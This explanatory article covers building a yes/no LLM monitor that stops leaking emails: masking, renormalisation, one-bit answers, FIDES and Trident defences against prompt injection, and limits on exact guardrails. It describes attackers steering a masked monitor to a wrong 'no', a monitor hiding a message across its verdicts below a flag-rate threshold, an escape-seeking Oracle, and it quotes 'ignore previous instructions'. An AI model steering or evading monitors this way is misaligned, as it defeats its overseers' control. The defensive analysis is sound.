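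| Corrupted logits reverse the verdict | "no" | sends | sends |

The comparison has to be exact. A program that looks for "no" anywhere in the answer will find it in "I cannot assess this email" and send the email. If the monitor's tokens include a leading space or a capital letter, the designer should list those spellings rather than loosen the test.

With this check in place, a mask is still useful because it keeps the company from holding harmless mail. If a monitor relied on its prompt instead of a mask and left 5% of its answers empty, as one judge did in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, the company would hold 500 of its 10,000 daily emails. With a working mask, it would hold only those affected by crashes and timeouts.

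Ordinary code can also catch some wrong verdicts. In Temporal's recipe, fixed rules run after the model and can change "safe" to "block" if the text contains an email address, a phone number or a banned word, but they can never change "block" to "safe". Similarly, the email system could hold any message with the customer list attached, whatever the monitor's verdict. Such a rule is as reliable as the check, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down, so a renamed or reworded copy of the list may get past it.

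### What the check still trusts

The check is short, but it depends on conditions outside its own code. Every email has to pass through it, so a second program with its own access to the mail server would defeat it. Each answer has to be applied to the email it was given for. If the software mixes up two simultaneous requests, or reuses a stored answer after a message has changed, a genuine "no" can release the wrong email. The question must also still be "does this leak?" rather than "is this safe?", because a "no" releases the email. The company also has to be running this version of the code, not one that someone has edited to clear a backlog.

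Attested hardware can help with the last of these. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an area where a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a key the manufacturer put in the chip. Another computer can verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the expected program. The fingerprints differ if even one character of the program has changed.

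*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes such an arrangement for AI companies that monitor their customers' chats. The company and the customer sign a joint plan, and an open-source classifier carries it out in a trusted execution environment. Both must sign again to change what the classifier looks for. The proposal is meant to protect customers from surveillance, but the email company could use the same technique to confirm which model, mask and check a provider runs.

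To cover every message, the monitor could sign each verdict together with a fingerprint of the email, and the mail server could refuse any email without a matching signature. That would prevent an email from bypassing the monitor or being sent on another email's verdict. The company would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the isolation between programs. Attestation also identifies code without testing it, so a chip would have signed for PyTorch 0.3 despite its faulty sampler.

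## What does forcing a yes or no do to the answer?

A mask makes the email monitor return a valid verdict even when the model would otherwise have written something else. It scales up the probabilities that "yes" and "no" already had. If those probabilities were very small, the verdict may contain almost no information about the email.

### Allowed mass

The allowed mass, A, is the total probability that the unmasked model gives to the allowed tokens. Masking sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and divides the probability of each allowed token by A, so that the probabilities add up to one again. This division is called renormalisation.

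Masking divides the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by the same number, A, so their ratio stays the same. In the earlier example with four tokens, A was 99.2%, so masking raised "yes" only from 87.4% to 88.1%.

The smaller A is, the more masking changes the distribution as a whole. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(q/p) over the new distribution, where p is a token's old probability and q its new one. After masking, q/p equals 1/A for every allowed token, so the divergence is −ln(A). By this measure, no other way of forcing a "yes" or "no" changes the distribution less.

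| "yes" before masking | "no" before masking | Other text | A | −ln(A) | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% yes, 60% no |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 40% yes, 60% no |
| 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 40% yes, 60% no |

In the first row, the model answers the question but is nearly undecided. In the last row, it puts 99.9% of the probability on other text, such as the start of a refusal. The email system gets the same verdicts in both cases, with no sign that the model wasn't answering the question in the last one.

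### How a mask can release an email

Suppose the email in the last row contains the customer list. Without a mask, the monitor nearly always returns something other than "yes" or "no", so the exact check described earlier holds the email. The email goes out only if the monitor samples "no", which has a probability of 0.06%. The mask raises that probability to 60%. Under greedy decoding, the unmasked monitor always returns other text, which is a visible format failure, while the masked one always returns "no", which is a valid but wrong verdict.

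A sender can try to cause this on purpose, for instance by adding a passage that makes the model refuse or a puzzle that it starts to solve. The sender then only needs "no" to be slightly likelier than "yes", even if both are unlikely. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts most of its probability on forbidden words such as "great" and "huge". Under the mask, the model picks the likeliest word left, "real", and produces the valid but wrong phrase "real disaster".

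Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?* that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and any prior reasoning stay the same. For a single token, this follows because masking divides the correct verdict's probability by A, which is at most one. In the example, the chance of a correct "yes" rises from 0.04% to 40%.

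The proof counts an unreadable answer as wrong, which makes sense for a benchmark. In the email system, an unreadable answer delays a message, but a wrong "no" leaks one. Masking raises the chances of "yes" and "no" by the same factor, so it also makes a wrong "no" more likely. The proof also assumes that the allowed set includes the correct answer, but a yes-or-no mask rules out "I can't tell", which may be the right response to an unreadable attachment.

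### When the answer has several tokens

With longer answers, masking also changes the relative odds of the valid answers. At each step, the mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid answer, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model chooses every digit at random, so each of the 32 strings has a probability of 1/32. Sampling from the unmasked model and discarding the invalid strings would produce each of the 17 valid ones 1/17 of the time.

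Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model picks 0 half the time, and after a 0 the mask allows only zeros. The other 16 strings share the remaining half.

The exact correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model, continuing from that token, would produce a valid answer. That chance is 1/16 after a 0, because the model must generate four more zeros, and 1 after a 1. The weights for the first digit are therefore 1/2 × 1/16 and 1/2 × 1, which scale to probabilities of 1/17 for a 0 and 16/17 for a 1.

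Masking could distort the answers of a monitor with the labels "leak" and "no leak" if the model often starts to write "no attachment found". After "no", the mask would allow only "leak", so all those answers would become "no leak". *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a two-token answer gets a probability of 40% under masking when it should get 6.25%.

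In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that masking gives the correct distribution only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid answer. When they tested Qwen3-8B on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the gap between the masked and correct distributions ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. They also prove that computing the exact correction is intractable for grammars in general, because it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a hard puzzle.

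Özgü and colleagues instead estimate it by generating 1,000 unmasked outputs for a grammar, recording which are valid, and training a small model to predict validity from the grammar checker's state and the next token. On 14 grammars for a programming task, this brought the distribution about four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, at nearly the same speed. On one of four database queries, masking was closer.

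An email monitor can often avoid estimation. The fixed-choice report described earlier has only 64 possible versions, given two verdicts, four attachments and eight rules. The software can have the model score all 64 without a mask, then scale the scores to add up to one. This restores the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid reports, though those probabilities may still be wrong about the email.

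### First tokens and full answers

Forcing a one-token verdict discards whatever the model would have written next. For example, a reply that starts with "No" might have continued "No recipient is listed, so I can't judge this", which isn't a verdict of no. The restriction can't distort later steps, because a one-token verdict has none.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first token disagrees with its full answer. They gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. They then checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its full reply. With the loosest instruction, the two differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest.

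Refusals caused many of the mismatches but not all. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the mismatch rate ranged from 9% to 51% across the six models. The model with the 51% rate scored 41.0% on its full answers and 34.9% on its first tokens, while the strongest model scored only 0.4 points lower on its first tokens than on its full answers.

First tokens were also easier to sway than full answers. When the prompt included a sample question that ended "Answer: C", the first token of the largest Llama 2 model favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. Its full answers were spread more evenly. A worked example ending in "no" could similarly bias a monitor's first token towards "no". *Look at the Text* (2024) also found full answers more robust to changes in the question, except in the one model whose first tokens and full answers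 agreed.

These models are about three years old, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger ones, so a current model told to answer in one word probably does much better. The company can check by running its monitor on a few hundred emails with and without the mask and comparing the verdicts.

### The 2024 dispute over accuracy

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring a specific output format made models worse at reasoning. GPT-4o mini got 94.6% of school maths problems right in free text, 87.0% in a mode that produces JSON, and 91.7% when the interface enforced a specific JSON layout. On classification tasks, which are closer to a monitor's work, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

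Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON reply, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the structured-generation company .txt, objected that the prompts weren't comparable. One of the prompts for JSON told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the model scored slightly higher on each when the software enforced the structure:

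| Task | Structure not enforced | Structure enforced |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 77% | 78% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

On the names task, both figures come from the same JSON prompt, with and without enforcement. With a plain-text prompt and no enforcement, the model scored only 65% to 66%. The company sells this technology, but Kurt published the code. An independent test, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, still found a drop on the shuffled objects task, from 97% in free text to 86% with an enforced layout.

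### Prompt, mask or scoring

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On average across six open-weight models, asking alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

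One of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, was 59 points less accurate on competition maths when the interface enforced an unfamiliar XML grammar. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar accepted.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the mask. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The largest model got 76.0% right in free text, 70.8% when the prompt described a JSON format, and 47.6% when the mask also enforced that format. They argue that the mask forces the model to begin with tokens to which it assigns very low probability, and that this disrupts the rest of the answer.

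Differences in scoring may explain much of this disagreement. The 70.8% counts correct answers in any format. In the paper's main comparison, where answers also had to be in the right format, the same model got 47.0% with only a prompt and 47.6% with the mask. That fits the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, who count wrongly formatted answers as incorrect and found that masking helped when the prompt and format were the same. But scoring doesn't explain why, on the easier school problems, the mask lowered the same model's score from 91.1% to 86.4% even when only correctly formatted answers counted.

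An example from Reddy and colleagues suggests another cause. The model is asked "If 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x?" in a format that allows only an answer. The masked model gives 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, one step short of the solution. When it can write a draft first, it correctly answers 14.

A yes-or-no monitor has the same limitation, because its one token has to come straight after the question. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that a model with a finite set of outputs and no room to reason can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can. Many leaks are obvious enough for such a model to catch, but others take several steps to detect, such as noticing that a recipient left the company last month and that the attachment is an internal forecast.

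### Reasoning before the verdict

Reddy and colleagues propose a remedy called draft-conditioned decoding, which calls the model twice. The model first writes a draft without the mask, then reads the question and the draft and answers with the mask applied. By then the valid tokens are much more likely, so the mask has less to change.

| Model and test | Mask only | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|
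| 1 billion parameters, school maths | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 14 billion parameters, school maths | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, MATH500 | 47.6% | 58.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, formal logic | 18.7% | 25.6% |
| Average of six models and four tests | 32.9% | 43.5% |

The draft both lets the model reason and raises the total probability of the allowed tokens, so these gains don't show which matters more. Even with the draft, the largest model still scored well below the 76.0% it reached in free text on MATH500.

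Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-call method on 72 combinations of model, task and format. The method significantly improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in 2. Letting the model think and then give a formatted answer in the same call improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11.

The strongest models may need this less, but they probably still need it sometimes. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower on AIME, a hard maths competition, when answering in a structured format, and suggests that earlier tests were too easy to show a loss. Small models are more at risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following the format can be a substantial part of the task for models under 3 billion parameters, and names "wrong answer, valid schema" as the outcome to worry about.

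A monitor needs enough space to reason before it gives its verdict. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that switching to the constrained answer too early lowered performance on school maths problems by more than 30% but made little difference on classification. The email system should receive only the verdict, because the reasoning is unrestricted text.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning raises overall accuracy in safety classification but can reduce the share of harmful cases caught when the monitor may raise very few false alarms. The paper also compared scores taken from token probabilities with confidence scores that the model writes out. At a false alarm rate of 1%, monitors using the written scores caught on average only 15.5% of the target cases with reasoning and 10% without, and they caught none in several datasets. A company that can tolerate few false alarms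 should therefore test the monitor with and without reasoning at that rate, and take its score from the token probabilities.

### A third label

If the right answer is sometimes "I can't tell", the designer can add a label such as "unclear" to both the prompt and the allowed set. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* shows why this is needed, using the example of a program that reads receipts. If the model is given a photo of an elephant, it should be able to reply that the photo isn't a receipt, but it can't if the output format only has fields for a receipt.

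The email system needs no new code for this, because it sends a message only on "no" and holds everything else. But it will hold more mail if the model uses the label too often, which the company can measure on ordinary emails.

Greedy decoding can release an email even when most of the probability is on labels that would hold it, just as it can when "yes" has several spellings. If "yes" has 35%, "unclear" 25% and "no" 40%, greedy decoding returns "no", although "yes" and "unclear" would both have held the email and together have 60%. The software can instead require "no" to have more than half of the probability, or a higher share if leaks would be especially harmful.

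A third label doesn't catch every refusal. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models sometimes refused in their own words even though "Refused" was one of the options. A mask blocks the start of such a refusal, so the verdict becomes whichever label has the most remaining probability, which may be "no".

### Recording the allowed mass

The software can detect this by adding up the probabilities of the allowed tokens before it applies the mask. If the sum is below a set threshold, it holds the email regardless of the verdict. With a threshold of 50%, it would accept the first row of the earlier table and hold the other two. The model has already computed all the logits, so this adds very little computation.

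Tuccio and colleagues use unmasked probabilities for a similar reason when they train models to write under a grammar. Renormalisation can give a high probability to a valid answer made of unlikely tokens, but the answer's unmasked probability is still low. ShieldGemma applies a milder version of the same idea by including a constant that pulls its score towards 50% in such cases.

The allowed mass includes all accepted spellings of "yes" and "no". A model that usually begins "The answer is yes" may have a low allowed mass on every email and still judge them well, so the company should record the usual values on ordinary mail before setting a threshold for that model. A high allowed mass shows only that the model was answering in the expected form, since the model could put 99.9% on "no" and still be wrong.

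The company can't record A with the classifier head described earlier, because A depends on a total over all the logits and that head computes only those for "yes" and "no". To record A, the company has to keep the full output layer, at least for a sample of its mail.

A company that rents its model may not be able to get token probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who wanted them as a confidence signal found that GPT-5.1 returned them for ordinary text but returned an empty list when the interface enforced a JSON format. GPT-5.2 did the same, while the older GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. OpenAI may have changed this since, but its current GPT-6 models don't accept requests for token probabilities when they reason.

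If the company doesn't have the probabilities, it can leave the mask off, ask for one word and rely on the exact check. When the allowed mass is low, the monitor will usually return something other than "no", and the email system will hold the message. The system will also hold some harmless mail because of stray formatting, but the company can read what the monitor wrote and see why.

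## What harm does a one-bit answer prevent?

A mistaken or manipulated monitor can give a verdict that has nothing to do with the email, but it can still pass on only one of two words to whoever reads its answer.

If an attacker gains full control of the email monitor's answers, for example through text hidden in a message, limiting those answers to "yes" or "no" prevents the attacker from putting any other text in them. Without that limit, the monitor might answer with an instruction such as "forward the archive to this address", which is dangerous if the assistant reads the monitor's comments and can act on them. It might also quote a confidential file that it had read for comparison, or invent a reason for an employee to release a held message.

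An attacker who controls the monitor's answer can only send or hold emails that the assistant has already written. Sending them all has the same effect as having no monitor, and holding them all stops the company's mail. Holding one urgent warning while sending the rest could do more harm than either. But the attacker can't use the monitor to write a new email, change a recipient or add an attachment.

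Even without a mask, the exact check described earlier gives the email system much of this protection, because a page of text from the monitor has the same effect as "yes". The mask matters when the raw answer also goes elsewhere, such as to a dashboard that staff read or back to the assistant.

### Low-bandwidth Oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this kind of restriction for AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. An Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest reward from escaping its confinement. They also assume that at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its release, perhaps by manipulating its readers, so an Oracle free to give any answer will choose that one.

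Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth" Oracle can choose only from a list of answers, none of which leads to escape. It would still prefer an answer that let it escape, but it can't give one, so the argument works whatever its intelligence or motives. The extreme case is a single question that the Oracle can answer only "yes" or "no". They consider it highly unlikely that either word would get the Oracle released. For richer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

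The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The answer is the only way out.** The Oracle can't affect the world through anything else.
- **Every listed answer is harmless.** The designer has to establish this, and the restriction itself does nothing to make it true.
- **The Oracle's reward depends only on its next answer.** Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together.

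Using several Oracles raises the same problem as a series of answers. Suppose the designer trusts messages of up to 5 bits but needs a 10-bit answer, and asks two Oracles for 5 bits each. Each half is one of 32 harmless messages, but some of the 1,024 combinations may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

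They also warn against questions whose answers can make themselves true, such as which share price will rise, since investors may buy whatever the Oracle names. The email monitor's answer can't change whether a message contains the customer list. The assumption about future rewards is harder to satisfy. A deployed language model receives no reward that the company could limit to one email, and nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably from its weights. Checking each email in a fresh session at least keeps the monitor from seeing its earlier verdicts.

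### Bits per verdict

By information theory, a monitor with M distinguishable outputs can convey at most log2(M) bits per call. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies this bound to AI agents and notes that processing the output afterwards can't add information. Metere also counts a refusal as an output, which makes the bound log2(M + 1).

| Output | Possible outputs | Bits per call | Bits in 10,000 calls |
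|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| "yes", "no" or no valid answer | 3 | 1.6 | about 16,000 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | about 67,000 |
| 200 free tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000^200 | about 3,300 | about 33 million |

The last row is 200 times log2(100,000), which is 16.6. The result is slightly too high for readable text because different token sequences can spell the same words. The second row describes what the monitor returns, but the email system still only sends or holds, so its action carries one bit.

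The bits add up over many calls. Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts can carry 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is about 200 words of plain text. The company in the example sends enough email to produce that many verdicts in a day. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into 256 verdicts.

A monitor would encode a message in its verdicts only if somebody had tampered with it or it had learned to do so, and the message would need a receiver who could see the verdicts or their effects. The company can also lower the limit by tracking how often the monitor outputs "yes". If staff would step in once it flagged more than 1% of 10,000 emails, the verdicts could carry at most about 810 bits without alerting them, because only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences contain so few "yes" answers. To carry the full 10,000 bits, the monitor must be free to output "yes" about half the time.

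### How FIDES uses output types

Microsoft researchers have built the idea into software for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and calendars. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. If the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, has read untrusted text, the policy can block any call with serious consequences.

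Applied strictly, this would stop the agent from doing much after it had read its first email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the planner. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. FIDES stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planner only their names.
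2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. Constrained decoding limits the answer to true or false.
3. The planner reads this one value.
4. If it is true, the second model extracts the details into another variable. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker who wrote one of the emails can control the true-or-false answer, but can't use it to tell the planner to do something else, such as forward the mailbox.

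FIDES includes an answer's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean (true or false) ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then allow an action influenced by an untrusted Boolean but block the same action if the planner has read untrusted text. Costa and colleagues justify this by noting that the attacker's influence is "limited to 1 bit", and they consider a Boolean alone unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. However, the attacker still writes the event's details, which reach the calendar unread.

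*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an isolated model can pass Booleans, numbers and fixed choices to the model that acts, because none of these can express a command. In the paper's shopping agent, the isolated model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. A review that says "ignore previous instructions" then reaches the agent only as two numbers. A fake review full of praise would also get through, as two high scores, but the paper excludes misleading inputs from the attacks it considers.

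Requiring a numeric answer doesn't by itself limit how much information the answer can carry. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits, but an integer of unlimited size can carry any number of bits, and so can a list of unlimited length. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason, and the designer should cap the size of numbers too.

### What stopped the attacks on FIDES

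Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting and marked as untrusted every type of field that any attack used. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. The table gives the number of successful attacks with GPT-4o as the model, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

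| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, reads all tool results | 152 | 0 |
| Hides tool results and can't inspect them | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With the policy checks, no attacks succeeded even against the basic planner, which has no isolated model, so the checks were enough to stop these attacks. Without the checks, FIDES could reveal an untrusted variable to the planner and act on it, and 21 attacks succeeded. The planner in the middle row needed no checks because it never saw the attacker's text.

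Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. So none of the results come from restricting the output type, and the benchmark didn't test whether it is safe to let an untrusted Boolean influence an action.

FIDES's advantage in these tests was that it completed more tasks under the same checks. With no attacks, it completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic planner. Without checks, the basic planner completed 84%.

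Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) states that whatever the isolated model returns keeps the untrusted label and can't trigger a privileged action on its own, which is a stricter rule than the Boolean exception. Developers have to label their data sources, and the software treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A mislabelled inbox would therefore undo the protection, however few bits each answer had.

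Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) later tested typed answers against attacks in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their system hides comments, reviews and similar text from a web-browsing agent. The agent can ask an isolated model about the hidden text but gets back only a Boolean, a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the attacks they tested succeeded. They claim security only for the agent's sequence of actions, and they require the user's approval before the isolated model may return free text.

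### A budget for the whole task

FIDES labels each answer with its own capacity but keeps no running total, so an agent that asks 30 yes-or-no questions about an attacker's email lets in up to 30 bits. *Trident* (2026) describes an agent system that does keep a total. Before a task starts, an administrator sets one budget for answers drawn from untrusted text and another for feedback. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among k categories uses log2(k) bits. A report that a query or tool call succeeded or failed uses one bit of the feedback budget if the outcome could depend on hidden data.

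If the two budgets are β and σ bits, and the user's inputs and the models' random choices are held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible steps. When both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the sequence. The researchers checked the proof in Lean.

The bound grows quickly with larger budgets. In tests on 45 tasks where the agent had to read text containing an attack, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. The low ends of those ranges total 24 bits, which allows nearly 17 million sequences, and the proof doesn't show that any of them is harmless.

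The budgets in these tests were too large to stop anything, so the protection came from hiding the text, restricting the tools and asking the user. Against an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1, 68.1% of attacks succeeded. *Trident* reduced this to 4.1% when the user approved every request, and to zero when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Replaying the runs with both budgets capped at 32 bits lowered the 4.1% to 3.1%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%.

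### Information outside the verdict

The one-bit bound covers the word that the monitor returns. Anything else that varies with the email and that somebody can observe adds to it:

- **Response time.** If an observer can tell eight different delays apart, a yes-or-no answer has 16 distinguishable outcomes and can carry 4 bits.
- **Token probabilities.** A 32-bit score passed along with the verdict can add up to 32 bits.
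- **Error messages.** A simple failure adds a third outcome, but a detailed message may quote part of the email or of the monitor's answer.
- **Reasoning text.** A monitor that reasons for 2,000 tokens before it answers "no" produces text with a capacity of about 33,000 bits. Storing it beside the verdict does no harm until a person or another model reads it.

The formal guarantees also leave out some of these. Costa and colleagues' model excludes timing, the length of network packets, and what an observer could infer from the order of the tool calls. The proof in *Trident* assumes the planner can't see timing, token counts or private logs.

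The company can pass on only the email monitor's verdict and replace every error with the same fixed response. The sender may have influenced the monitor's reasoning, so the assistant shouldn't read it. Staff who investigate held messages may need to read it, but they should treat it as they would the suspicious email itself.

### What one wrong "no" can release

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument requires every answer on the list to be harmless. A one-bit limit restricts the monitor's output, but the harm depends on what the software does with that output. In the email system, the word "no" is harmless to read, but it causes the software to send the message. If the customer list is a five-megabyte attachment, a one-bit verdict releases 40 million bits of confidential data.

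Security researchers call a similar problem branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* introduced the term in January 2026 for attacks that trick an agent into taking a dangerous but valid path through a plan written in advance, for instance with a fake button on a web page. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which existing branch such an agent takes but can't add new ones. The email system has two branches, send and hold, and an attacker who wants to get the customer list out needs only the send branch.

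*Trident* also acknowledges that even one disclosed bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it. When users made requests such as "do what this email says" and approved everything, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The planner never read the attacker's text, but the attacker's instruction looked like the ones the user had asked the agent to follow.

A one-bit answer is only as safe as the worse of the two actions it can trigger. If "no" moves an email to a folder that an employee reviews, a wrong answer does little harm. If "no" triggers a wire transfer or the publication of a file, a wrong answer can do as much harm as having no monitor, or more if people have relaxed other precautions because they trust the monitor.

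The designer can reduce this harm by restricting each branch in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a system that limits what each branch of a plan may do, including which internet domains it may contact and which parameters it may pass to tools. An example policy in *Trident* permits one payment of at most $5,000, and only to a supplier already on file. Under that policy, a false answer about an invoice could still send money to the wrong supplier, but it could not send more than $5,000 or pay the attacker's own account.

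The email company could likewise let a "no" release messages only to addresses it has dealt with before, and have an employee approve any message to anyone else that has a large attachment. The monitor would still give a one-bit answer, but a wrong "no" could no longer send the whole customer list to a stranger.

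## Can the yes or no itself be guaranteed correct?

Restricting the email monitor to one bit limits what a wrong verdict can do, but the monitor can still answer "no" to a leak. Ordinary code can rule out that error for some policies, such as a ban on a list of phrases. For a policy that depends on what an email means or what its attachment does, the best available guarantee is usually a bound on how often the monitor is wrong, and the bound holds only for emails like those used to test it.

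### When a monitor can always be right

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long consider a language model that can produce every finite text. They prove that some monitor can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy, meaning the set of forbidden texts, is decidable (Theorem 1). A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly report whether the text is forbidden.

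If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the monitor. Conversely, a monitor that is never wrong can be used to build an algorithm that decides the policy. To decide whether a text is forbidden, the algorithm searches through the model's prompts and random seeds until it finds a pair that produces the text, then gives the prompt and the text to the monitor. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.

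If the policy is undecidable, every monitor is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a monitor were wrong about only finitely many, a list of exceptions could correct them all, and the corrected monitor would decide the policy. A monitor that never misses a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a larger model doesn't change this, because the theorem covers anything a computer can compute. Randomness doesn't help either, because a monitor that answers partly at random is still wrong at least half the time on some text.

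It is decidable whether an email contains a phrase from a banned list. A finite automaton, like the one that recognises "yes" and "no", can find any phrase on the list by reading the email once.

However, no monitor can correctly predict what every program will do. Suppose the policy forbids attaching any script that would delete a file. For any program P, one can write a script that simulates P, then deletes a file if P finishes. This script is forbidden exactly when P finishes. A monitor that was always right about such scripts could therefore determine, for every program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

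The policy becomes decidable if it forbids only scripts that delete a file within their first million steps, because the monitor can run the script for that many steps in an isolated environment and check whether it deletes one. Similarly, an algorithm can recognise every false statement of arithmetic that involves only addition, though no algorithm can do this for arithmetic in general.

"Does this email leak confidential data?" is not yet a policy in this sense, because nobody has defined the set of forbidden emails. If the company defines a leak as any email that contains a row of the customer table, the policy is decidable without a language model but misses paraphrases. The company could instead define a leak by what the recipient would do with the email. Amer and colleagues prove that such a policy is undecidable for an idealised recipient with unlimited time and memory who carries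 out any program encoded in a message. They don't claim this for human readers, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an exact email monitor is possible.

### Where the theorem stops

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. Any policy on a finite set of texts is decidable, because a table could list the right verdict for each one. An exact monitor therefore exists for every length limit, but if the policy is undecidable for texts of unlimited length, no algorithm can take any given limit and construct the monitor for it. The table would also be too large to build. For emails of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 100, it would need 10^2,000 entries, and somebody would have to know the right verdict for each.

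The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any distribution of emails, a finite list of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what people send. A monitor that passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else never misses a forbidden email, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one email in 1,000. This too proves that such a monitor exists without showing how to build it. But it means a monitor's infinitely many errors could nearly all be on texts nobody ever sends.

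Exact enforcement is possible when the policy lists forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. No algorithm can tell from the text of every script whether it will delete a file, but an operating system can refuse each deletion as the script attempts it. The email system can likewise refuse every message to an address outside an approved list. But if the policy forbids delivering a certain kind of text, the monitor has to classify the text before it goes out, which is the original problem.

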